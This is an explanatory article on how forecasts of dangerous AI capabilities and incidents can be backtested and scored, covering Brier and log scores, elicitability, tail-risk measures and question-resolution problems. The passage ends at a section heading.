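# Backtesting probabilistic forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities and incidents

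## What does backtesting a forecast of AI danger involve?

A backtest compares forecasts with outcomes that are now known. Each forecast must have used only the information available at its date. Banks backtest their estimates of trading losses, and weather services check their forecast chances of rain against whether it rained. Researchers, companies and amateur forecasters now make numerical forecasts about the dangers of artificial intelligence, such as when a system will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, how many harmful incidents will occur next year, and how likely a catastrophe is. Some of these forecasts have reached their dates, so anyone can grade them. Judging how meaningful the grades are is harder, and their meaning can depend on details such as the wording of a question.

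### One forecast, from question to score

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey of 421 people that the website AI Digest kept open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with a "pre-mitigation" score (its rating without safeguards) of High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. On OpenAI's scale, which ran from Low to Critical, a system reached High if it let an expert develop a novel threat or gave people with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyse the answers, gives the starting level as Medium and the respondents' median probability of a rise to High as 30%.

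In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework behind the question with one that tracked only biological and chemical capability in this area. In May the organisers announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous, which would have left every forecast on it unscored. Later that year OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses websites and runs code for its user, as High for biology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. The organisers finally resolved the question as Yes. Epoch AI says a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to meet the old definition.

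With Yes coded as 1, the median forecast gets a Brier score of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The 30% forecast may still have been reasonable, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and one result is not enough to distinguish a bad forecast from an unlucky one.

The forecasting platform Metaculus posted the same question as *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). Nine forecasters together gave it a 40% probability, which would earn a Brier score of 0.36 if the answer is Yes. A July 2026 copy of the page shows 10%, which would score 0.81, and the question is still unresolved. Anyone who grades this forecast has to choose which date's probability to use and who decides the outcome.

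### How the scoring works

A probabilistic forecast can be a single probability, as here, a set of quantiles, or a whole distribution. A quantile is the value that an outcome has a given probability of falling at or below; the median is the 50% quantile. The resolution is the ruling on what happened, based on criteria the organisers wrote in advance.

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events to which she gave a 30% probability happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who knows that one question in five usually resolves Yes can answer 20% to every question and be well calibrated, but those answers don't help anyone decide which events to worry about. They lack sharpness, which is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. A forecaster adds information only if she does better than a baseline forecast,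 which is a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Then:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Lower is better for both. Both are also proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose she believes the probability is q and reports p. Her expected score is

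q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so she gets the best expected grade by reporting what she believes. Some plausible rules don't have this property. If the grade were the absolute difference between p and y, someone who believed 30% would do best by reporting 0.

Because of the leftover q(1 − q), even an ideal forecaster expects a Brier score above zero on uncertain questions. Metaculus defended its average of 0.207 on 64 AI questions by arguing that a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to do worse than that on any question whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. Always answering 50% gets 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages 0.33. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline's score on the same questions.

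The table below grades two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, on five invented questions about a single year.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Brier, Ana | Brier, Ben | Log, Ana | Log, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer reports a High rating for biology | Yes | 60% | 90% | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| The best score on a hacking benchmark passes 80% | Yes | 70% | 95% | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
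| A database records more than 1,000 incidents | No | 40% | 5% | 0.160 | 0.003 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| A developer withdraws a model over a safety fault | No | 30% | 5% | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| An AI-run cyberattack closes a hospital | Yes | 20% | 2% | 0.640 | 0.960 | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Average | | | | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Ben wins on the Brier score but loses on the log score, where he does worse than a constant 50% forecast would (0.69). The hospital question accounts for his entire loss. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so Ben's 2% scores only 0.32 worse than Ana's 20% on that question, and his bolder forecasts on the other four make up the difference. The log score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches 0. Forecasts of AI danger often look like this table, with several ordinary questions and one that matters most, so the choice of scoring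 rule can determine who looks competent. Ben's forecasts are plainly sharper than Ana's, but five questions are too few to show whose are better calibrated.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts that are distributions. It adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome falls below each possible threshold.

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants to top a ranking has other incentives. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who thinks a presidential election is 50–50 but picks a winner anyway and bases every other political forecast on that guess. Half the time the forecaster scores extremely well, and so has a much higher chance of finishing first than by reporting honest uncertainty.

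### Three exercises that share a name

People use the word "backtest" for three different exercises. The simplest is grading dated forecasts after the fact, as with the CBRN question. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, did this publicly on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra registered predictions on 13 December 2024, graded them after the organisers posted the resolutions, and registered a new set for 2026. Paleka and colleagues regard waiting for open questions to resolve as the gold standard for testing a forecaster, but the wait can last months or years.

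Researchers who want results immediately rerun a model on past data only. They pick a past date, restrict the model to information available then, and ask it to forecast events between that date and the present. But later knowledge can leak in, sometimes through the question itself. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the model has evidence that the test is being run in 2025, it can deduce that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved Yes.

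In banking, a backtest is a pass-or-fail test of a risk model. The model forecasts a risk measure such as Value at Risk, a level that losses should exceed on only, say, 1% of days, and the examiner compares the forecasts with the losses that follow. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, call this a traditional backtest. The bank passes unless the data reject the hypothesis that its procedure is correct. A pass does not show that the procedure is correct, because models can be bad in too many ways for the examiner to control the test's power, the probability that it detects a bad model. Nolde and Ziegel propose adding comparative backtests, which score one procedure against another. These require an elicitable risk measure, meaning that some scoring function gives the best expected score to its true value.

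A regulator can use a Brier score to see which of two forecasters did better, but not to judge whether the better one is good enough to rely on.

### What counts as dangerous, and as an incident

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous operation. In practice, developers decide which capabilities count as dangerous in their own safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) surveys those frameworks and finds them most valuable for risks where a new model adds danger beyond that of existing tools and where the harm to public safety could be severe.

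The frameworks then set thresholds, levels of capability at which the developer must act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and leave out how likely or severe the harm would be. Developers also measure added danger against different baselines. So a respondent who foresaw the High rating predicted one company's assessment of its own product, which is a separate forecast from whether anyone comes to harm.

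An AI incident, in the broad sense, is a recorded event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two working definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event". The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of a specified set of harms, and it classifies events that could plausibly lead to those harms as hazards. A near miss can therefore count as an incident in the database but not in the OECD's monitor, so a forecast of "the number of AI incidents" can't be resolved unless it specifies a source.

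### The kinds of forecast in use

There are roughly six kinds of AI danger forecast, and they differ a good deal in how soon they can be checked against an outcome. The best known kind predicts when a capability will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates can't be graded yet because neither event has happened.

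Forecasts of benchmark scores are much easier to check. Binksmith and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the best result by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and could compare the predictions with the actual score when the year ended. Forecasts of company risk levels, such as the CBRN rating, also resolve on a set date, but the company that builds the system decides the answer.

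Statistical models forecast incident counts by extending a past series. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) fits three such models to records of deepfake incidents and projects the next 12 months. In one projection incidents level off at 8.8 a month, in another they climb to 16.4, and in the third they fall to 2.6. The 95% intervals around the highest and lowest projections, 12 to 21 and 0 to 6, do not overlap, so at least one of them must miss the actual count.

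Forecasts of losses come from scenario models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates a scenario's risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much language models add to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks such as ransomware against small firms. This added risk, called the marginal risk, is hard to backtest because we can observe the attacks in a year with AI but not how many would have happened that year without it.

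In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 0.5% probability to an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026, meaning AI systems that operate under no human's control and that even the US military could not stop. If this doesn't happen by then, her forecast will get a Brier score of 0.000025, and a 5% forecast would get 0.0025. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the second forecast put the risk ten times higher.

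### Why banks have a routine and AI risk does not

Weather services and banks can test their forecasts routinely because each day brings new weather and each working day brings a trading gain or loss, which gives them hundreds of broadly similar cases a year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts AI risk models with flood models. An actuary can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for a catastrophe in order to test the model would defeat the model's purpose.

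The workshop's participants suggested substitutes such as varying a model's inputs to see how much its result changes, or checking one component against a trial that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers. These checks can expose a fragile model, but even if a model passes them, its estimate of the overall risk can be wrong.

Other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents, but analysis of AI incidents is still nascent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods, but it does not define those methods, as Jackson and colleagues note. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to compare the predictions of influential models with outcomes as evidence accumulates.

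No regulator appears to run a bank-style backtest of AI risk forecasts, although several people have borrowed parts of the idea. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international banking rules, for AI developers, including safety buffers that grow with risk and plans for emergency shutdown. None of them backtests forecasts. Mehta proposes testing the system through staged exercises, and concedes that AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and changes over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years.

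*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading systems, goes further in practice. Saks reconstructs well-known forecasts of AI progress as of their publication dates and widens their error ranges to allow for the number of model variants the forecasters could have tried. Before calculating anything, Saks predicted that one range would widen by a factor of at least 2.3, but the book reports that it widened by a factor of 1.285. The correction comes from finance and assumes a stable series of independent results. Saks admits that AI progress doesn't meet this assumption.

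*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) is the proposal closest to a supervisory regime. An outside agency would run forecasting models with read-only access to developers' code and research notes, and a high enough forecast probability of disaster would trigger a pause. Each forecast would have precisely defined terms, like a betting contract. One example is the probability that a biological incident causes at least a million deaths worldwide by 1 June 2029, with access to a future OpenAI model contributing substantially, given that OpenAI releases the model without enhanced safeguards. Because such events are too rare to test forecasters on, the models would first have to perform well against human forecasters on more common events, such as model releases and less severe security incidents. Success on those events would not establish whether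 the models can also forecast disasters that kill a million people.

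## Which AI risk quantities can be scored?

Suppose a forecaster says that the 99th percentile of next year's losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks is $10 billion, and the losses turn out to be $4 billion. That doesn't settle whether she was right, because we observe only one loss, not the distribution it came from. *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2017) contrasts this with a horse race, where the track announces the winner afterward. A grader can still score forecasts of some quantities by averaging a suitable penalty over many outcomes, but for other quantities no penalty works, however many outcomes there are.

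Even when a quantity can be scored, the error measure has to suit the type of forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three hypothetical forecasters. A statistician who knows the process reports the true mean each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and wins by a wide margin on percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome. If the error is divided by the forecast instead, the optimist wins. The statistician loses on these three measures because she reports the mean, and only squared error is suited to scoring forecasts of the mean.

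### Matching the score to the quantity

A functional is a rule that takes a probability distribution and returns one feature of it, such as the mean, the median or the 99th percentile. A scoring function S(x, y) sets the penalty for reporting x when the outcome is y. It is consistent for a functional T if no forecaster can lower her expected penalty by reporting anything other than T of her own distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other report raises her expected penalty:

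E[S(T(F), Y)] < E[S(x, Y)] for every x other than T(F),

where the outcome Y follows the distribution F. A functional is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Osband developed the idea in a 1985 doctoral thesis on cost forecasting, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs, whether they report a probability or a whole distribution. Gneiting proves that applying a consistent scoring function to one feature of a reported distribution, such as its median, is a proper scoring rule. But that rule ignores everything else in the distribution.

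Squared error elicits the mean. If the forecaster's distribution has mean μ and a finite variance, her expected penalty for reporting x is

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(Y).

The forecaster can't change the variance, so she does best by reporting x = μ. The probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1, so the proof for the Brier score has the same form. Expected incident counts are also means. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021), which deals with random patterns of events, cites the general result that every finite expectation is elicitable.

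For a quantile the usual choice is the pinball loss. If the forecaster reports x as her α-quantile, the penalty is

(1 − α)(x − y) if y ≤ x, and α(y − x) if y > x.

At the 99th percentile, α is 0.99. If the forecast is $10 billion, a loss of $4 billion gives a penalty of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, while a loss of $14 billion gives 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. Raising the forecast x slightly increases the penalty at a rate of 1 − α when the outcome falls below x and reduces it at a rate of α when the outcome falls above x. On average, these effects cancel when the probability of an outcome at or below x is exactly α, so the expected penalty is lowest there. With α = 1/2, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error elicits the median.

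If the penalty doesn't match the quantity requested, such as a mean or median, forecasters have a reason to report a number other than their real estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks a database will record 100, 300 or 500 AI incidents next year, each with probability one third. Her mean and median are both 300. If the grader uses percentage error, her expected penalty is 80% for reporting 300 and 49% for reporting 100. She therefore does best by reporting the lowest number she considers possible.

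Forecasters are often not told which feature of their probability distribution to report. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that people asked to "predict" an outcome may give a mean, a median or a mode. He recommends specifying either the functional (the feature to report) or the scoring function before anyone forecasts. The survey question "when will AI be able to do this?" specifies neither, so two respondents with identical beliefs can answer with different years.

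### Why variance and average tail losses fail alone

Osband also found a test that every elicitable functional must pass. If two distributions share a value of the functional, every mixture of them must share it too. (An even mixture draws from one of the two distributions, chosen by a coin toss.) This is because the expected penalty under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected penalties under the two distributions, so a report that is best under both is also best under the mixture.

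No scoring function can elicit a variance alone, because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce a different variance. For example, a quantity that is certainly 0 and one that is certainly 1 both have variance 0, but their even mixture, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, has variance 1/4. A forecaster can still report the variance alongside the mean, because the variance equals E[Y²] − (E[Y])² and both expectations are elicitable. The midpoint of a 90% interval generally can't be elicited alone either, since it is half the sum of two quantiles. Grading an interval therefore requires both endpoints.

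Of the quantities that no scoring function elicits, Expected Shortfall (ES), the average loss in a given worst share of cases, caused the most trouble in banking. The pinball loss does elicit the related Value at Risk (VaR), a high quantile of the loss distribution. Consider ES for the worst 1% of years in two invented worlds. In one, AI-enabled attacks cost exactly $10 billion every year. In the other, they cost nothing in 99.5% of years and $20 billion in the remaining 0.5%. ES is $10 billion in both worlds. But an even mixture of the two has an ES of $12.5 billion, because attacks cost $20 billion in 0.25% of years and $10 billion in the rest of the worst 1%.

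Mixing changes the answer because it changes which years belong to the worst 1%. If the threshold stayed fixed, the average loss beyond it would be an ordinary expectation. This suggests asking for the threshold as well. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the pair of VaR and ES is elicitable under mild conditions, although ES by itself is not. They found a whole family of scoring functions for the pair, which Nolde and Ziegel write out with losses as positive numbers. One convenient member, for a reported 99th percentile v and a reported average e of the losses beyond it, is

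S(v, e, y) = [v + 100 × max(y − v, 0)] / e + ln e.

The factor 100 is 1 divided by the 1% tail, and e must be positive. The proof is easy for this version. The expected value of the bracket is smallest when v is the true 99th percentile, so that the probability of a loss above v is 1%. Its smallest value is the true ES, A, which equals v plus the average excess over v in the worst 1% of years. The expected score is then A/e + ln e, which is smallest when e = A.

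Two forecasters might both put the 99th percentile of annual losses at $10 billion, while one puts the average loss beyond it at $20 billion and the other at $40 billion. In a quiet year with a $4 billion loss, their penalties are 3.50 and 3.94, respectively. In a year with a $14 billion loss, they are 23.5 and 13.9. The more pessimistic forecaster's advantage in that one bad year offsets her disadvantage in about 22 quiet ones, so the ranking can depend on whether the record includes such a year.

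A simpler substitute for ES is median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond the threshold, which Kou and Peng (2014) recommend in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*. The median loss beyond the 99th percentile is the 99.5th percentile, so the pinball loss elicits it. One objection is that median shortfall ignores how bad the worst half of those losses could get. Kou and Peng reply that an average can hide this too. In their example, a possible loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks in proportion, and ES stays the same. The objection still has some force for AI catastrophes, because making the very worst losses ten times larger at the same probability would raise ES but not median shortfall.

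### What no score can reveal about the tail

People who worry about catastrophe often care about features of the loss distribution that lie beyond any percentile. One is the worst possible case, or upper endpoint. Another is the extreme value index, which measures how heavy the tail is. When the index is a positive number γ, the chance of exceeding a large loss x falls roughly like x^(−1/γ). Doubling the loss cuts the chance of exceeding it to about a quarter when γ = 0.5, but only to about half when γ = 1, where the mean is typically infinite.

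*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proved that neither is elicitable. Both are what the paper calls max-functionals, whose value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values, however little weight the more extreme distribution has. If a distribution in which everyone could die has a one-in-a-billion weight in the mixture, everyone's death is the worst case of the whole mixture.

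Max-functionals pass Osband's test, because mixing two distributions with the same value gives a distribution with that value. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore needed another argument. They considered a thin-tailed distribution, for which the right report is "low", and a heavy-tailed one, for which it is "high". Under a strictly consistent scoring function, "low" would have the better expected score for the thin-tailed distribution and "high" for the heavy-tailed one. As weight in a mixture of the two shifts from thin to heavy, the difference between the expected scores changes linearly, so the reports tie at some mixture. But that mixture has a heavy tail, so "high" is the right report and should have a strictly better expected score. This is a contradiction, so no such scoring function exists.

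Asking for a companion quantity makes it possible to score ES, but it doesn't help here. Brehmer and Strokorb show that in a wide range of settings, no finite list of reasonably well-behaved elicitable quantities is enough to determine a max-functional.

Even asking forecasters for the entire distribution doesn't let a score reliably detect a wrong tail. Suppose the true distribution has a thin tail, and a forecaster reports a mixture with 99.9% weight on the truth and 0.1% on a distribution with a far heavier tail. Her reported density is everywhere at least 0.999 times the true one, so her expected log score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Yet the two forecasts can imply very different worst cases. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that under every proper scoring rule, given finite expected scores, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score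 arbitrarily close to a perfect forecaster's.

The opposite error, leaving out a real danger, can be penalized just as lightly. Under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the expected penalty for an error is the squared gap between the true and reported cumulative distribution curves, added up over all thresholds. A forecast that omits a component with a true probability of 0.1% is off by at most 0.001 at any threshold, so the penalty at each threshold is at most one millionth.

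Brehmer and Strokorb note that in applications the index is often only a tool for extrapolating to a high quantile or a tail average, which are easier to elicit. An AI forecaster could likewise give the probability of more than a million deaths by 2030 instead of a worst case. That probability is elicitable, although a grader may wait a very long time for informative outcomes.

### Treating a mode as a median

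Heinrich showed in 2014 that the mode, the single most likely value, is not elicitable, which had been an open question when Gneiting wrote. Osband's test does not detect this failure either.

The best-known modal forecast about AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. They present it as the course of events they found most likely (the mode), but readers easily mistake the year in its title for a median. A hypothetical forecast of when some capability will arrive shows how that mistake affects grading.

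| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 33%, spread over many years |
| Probability of arrival by then | 10% | 30% | 45% | 57% | 67% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. Forecasts of arrival dates are often skewed this way, because a capability cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. A grader who mistakes 2027 for the median will expect the event to come after 2027 about half the time, but the forecaster gives that a 70% chance. If her probabilities were right, around seven of ten independent forecasts of this shape would have the event come after the stated year, and the grader would wrongly accuse her of a bias towards early dates. Scoring by absolute error would also penalise her for stating the mode, because under her own probabilities the average error is half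 a year larger for 2027 than for 2029.

The problem is worse for a scenario, because it combines many claims. Suppose there is a 35% probability that a developer automates its research and a rival steals its model, a 5% probability that only the automation happens, a 30% probability that only the theft happens, and a 30% probability that neither happens. The most likely scenario includes both events, even though automation has only a 40% probability and so probably won't happen. A grader who checks each claim in the most likely scenario should therefore expect some misses even from a perfect forecaster.

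Graders can score a forecast of the mode, the single most likely outcome, if they fix a list of options in advance. If the penalty is 0 for naming the option that occurs and 1 for naming any other, a forecaster does best by naming the most likely one. This works for calendar years, but it penalizes an error of one year as much as an error of thirty. A grader could instead accept any forecast within, say, a year of the outcome. Gneiting shows that the best forecast is then the midpoint of the most probable two-year window, which in general is neither the mode nor the median. Graders can avoid these problems by asking for the probability that each important claim will come true by a stated date.

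### Verdicts for AI risk

None of these statisticians wrote about AI. The table applies their results to quantities that AI forecasters report or that regulators might want.

| Quantity | Can a score elicit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event by a date | Yes | It is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1, so the Brier score works |
| Median arrival year | Yes, but only in part until the event arrives | Absolute error elicits a median; until arrival, forecasts of later years tie |
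| Expected incidents in a year | Yes | It is the mean of a count, so squared error works |
| Incidents per unit of use | Yes | It is a ratio of two means; squared error weighted by use works |
| 99th-percentile annual loss | Yes | It is a quantile, so the pinball loss works |
| Average loss beyond the 99th percentile | Only together with that percentile | Expected Shortfall fails Osband's test alone |
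| Expected deaths when the mean may be infinite | Only if the mean is finite | An infinite mean leaves no number to report, and no score can elicit how heavy the tail is |
| Most likely scenario | Only from a list fixed in advance | The mode of a continuous quantity is not elicitable |
| Worst possible case | No | It is a max-functional |
| Probability conditional on a capability | Yes, if the capability arrives | The Brier score works if it counts only in that case |
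| AI's share of total catastrophe risk | In theory | It is a ratio of two probabilities, but scoring it directly takes a catastrophe |
| Causal uplift from AI access | Only in an experiment | Ordinary records never show what would have happened without AI |

Scoring forecasts of an arrival year can reward misreporting if the grader leaves out events that haven't happened yet. Suppose a grader checks many forecasts like the invented one above at the end of 2028 and scores only those whose events have happened. By Gneiting's theorem on weighted scores, the forecaster then minimizes her expected absolute error by naming the median of her distribution given arrival by 2028. That median is 2027, two years earlier than her real one. The grader can remove this incentive by keeping every forecast and counting any year after 2028, whether forecast or actual, as 2029. Absolute error is then consistent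 for the median up to 2028, but forecasts of 2029, 2035 and 2060 all get the same score and can't be distinguished until more years have passed.

The expected number of incidents per hour of use depends on how the possible outcomes are weighted. Suppose next year will bring either 10 incidents in 1 billion hours of use or 20 incidents in 10 billion hours, with equal probability. The rate is either 10 or 2 per billion hours, which averages to 6. But expected incidents divided by expected hours is 15/5.5, or about 2.7 per billion hours. Scoring can elicit either number. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting 6 under squared error on the rate, or 2.7 if that error is multiplied by the hours of use. A regulator who wants the risk in a typical hour of use needs the lower number. If the question specifies only "the incident rate", forecasters have to guess which number the scoring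 rewards.

A conditional probability can be scored in much the same way. Suppose a forecaster believes an attack has probability q if a certain capability arrives, and she receives a Brier score only if it does. Her expected penalty is the usual expected Brier score multiplied by the probability of arrival, so she still does best by reporting q. Abaluck's question about deaths from a biological incident has this structure, with a model release as the condition.

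AI's share of catastrophe risk is the probability that AI is the cause, given that a catastrophe happens. Until one happens, we can't score a forecast of 5% against a forecast of 95%. Forecasters could instead estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and the probability of any catastrophe, and both estimates could be scored every year. But without a catastrophe, lower probabilities would simply score better. This wouldn't test the forecasters' estimates of AI's share, because halving both probabilities leaves the share unchanged.

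Expected deaths can be scored if the model gives them a finite mean. Squared error also needs a finite variance, but *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) shows that other scoring functions need only a finite mean. One that suits positive forecasts is y/x + ln x, where x is the forecast and y is the outcome. Its expected value is smallest when x is the mean. Real death tolls cannot exceed the number of people alive, so their true mean is finite. But a modeller who fits a heavy-tailed curve to past disasters without such a cap can easily get an infinite mean. Adding the cap makes the mean finite, but its value may then depend mostly on the cap and on the part of the curve where there are no data.

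Causal uplift, the difference that AI access makes to the probability of an attack, can't be scored, for the same reason that marginal risk is hard to backtest. A scoring function can only elicit features of outcomes that someone observes, and nobody observes what would have happened in the same year without AI. The difference in attack rates between groups that use AI and groups that don't is elicitable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because more capable groups may also adopt AI sooner.

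Uplift can be scored with a randomized experiment. In a wet-lab trial, for instance, researchers can toss a fair coin to decide whether each novice works with or without a model. They record success as 1 and failure as 0, then multiply the result by 2 for people with access and by −2 for people without. If 20% succeed with access and 12% without, the expected average is ½(2 × 0.20) + ½(−2 × 0.12) = 0.08, which is the uplift. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected squared error on this recoded outcome by reporting the uplift they expect. The trial measures uplift only on its own task, not how much AI adds to the number of real attacks.

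### Comparing forecasters and validating one

Some risk researchers think elicitability matters much less than this suggests. After Gneiting's result, many people in banking concluded that nobody could backtest ES. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed basing capital requirements on ES but kept VaR as the measure to backtest. In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Szekely (2014) called it a misconception that ES can't be backtested. They argue that elicitability is useful for choosing between models, but that a regulator has to judge each bank's model on an absolute scale. They also point out that regulators had never used VaR's elicitability to backtest it.

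They also built three tests of ES that do not rely on a scoring function. One of them divides the loss by the ES forecast on each day when the loss exceeds the VaR forecast, adds up these ratios, and divides the total by the number of such days the model predicts. If the model is right, the result should average 1, and a much larger result means that the model understates the risk. In one simulation with heavy-tailed returns, true losses were 22% larger than the model implied. Over 250 days, this test caught the error 52% of the time and the standard VaR test 37% of the time, both with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

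Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, accept that validating a single model does not require elicitability, but argue that validation alone can lead a regulator to approve the worse of two models. They simulated returns whose average shifts from day to day, then tested one model that tracks the shifts and another that uses the same long-run distribution every day. Traditional tests tended to accept the long-run model because it is correct given the little information it uses, even though the other model was much more informative. A comparative backtest can detect the difference, but only for an elicitable quantity.

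The objection is weaker for AI forecasts than for banks. Each bank has its own portfolio and losses, so a regulator can't rank two banks' models by their scores. AI forecasters mostly answer the same questions, and Acerbi and Szekely agree that scores are useful in that situation. The objection still applies when a developer estimates the risk from its own unreleased system, because outsiders may have no rival forecast to compare with and need to know whether the estimate is good enough on its own.

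In 2017 Acerbi and Szekely moved closer to their critics. They proposed a strict definition under which a quantity is backtestable only if some function of the forecast and the outcome averages zero when the forecast is right and rises steadily as the forecast rises. Elicitability turns out to be necessary for this, so variance and ES fail. For such cases they suggest what they call a ridge backtest, which brings in a second forecast. For ES at the 99% level, the examiner can average

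e − [v + 100 × max(y − v, 0)]

over the record. The average should be near zero if both forecasts are right, and negative if e is too low. The bracket is the same one as in the joint score, and its expected value is smallest when v is the true 99th percentile. A wrong v therefore always makes the reported ES look too low, never too high. A developer who understated its average tail loss could not hide this by also misreporting the threshold.

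## What must be fixed in advance for a backtest to be fair?

Even with a suitable scoring function, a grader needs to determine the outcome, and outcomes in AI are often open to dispute. Companies rewrite the risk categories that questions refer to, researchers revise their tests, and governments take actions that almost fit a question's wording. A grader who decides how to resolve these cases after the event can unintentionally change which forecaster scores best.

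### Targets that vanish or move

The survey that asked about OpenAI's CBRN rating also asked whether the company would raise its persuasion rating from Medium to High by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40%, according to Epoch AI. The April 2025 framework rewrite that disrupted the CBRN question also removed persuasion, and the persuasion question ended without a result. The new framework still covered biology, which was a reason to treat the CBRN question differently. But the organisers changed their minds about that question, which suggests its wording didn't make clear what to do if the framework changed.

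Voiding a question can change which forecast earns the best score. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that a model will deserve a High rating. She also expects the company to drop the category, which voids the question, in half of the cases where a model deserves High, and never otherwise. The question then resolves Yes 20% of the time and No 60% of the time, so the probability of a Yes, given that the question is not voided, is 0.20/0.80 = 25%. If the grader scores only questions that were not voided, she does best by reporting 25% instead of 40%. This can happen without bad faith, since the company might drop a category because it has become hard to measure just as models are getting good at it.

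A fallback rule written beforehand helps. For example, if the company drops the category, three named experts could apply the old definition to the published evidence. Organisers can also publish the questions they void, along with the forecasts, so readers can see how much of the record is missing.

Thresholds can also change while keeping their names. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A question about "Anthropic's threshold" therefore needs to specify the version in force on a particular date.

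### Thresholds met by judgement

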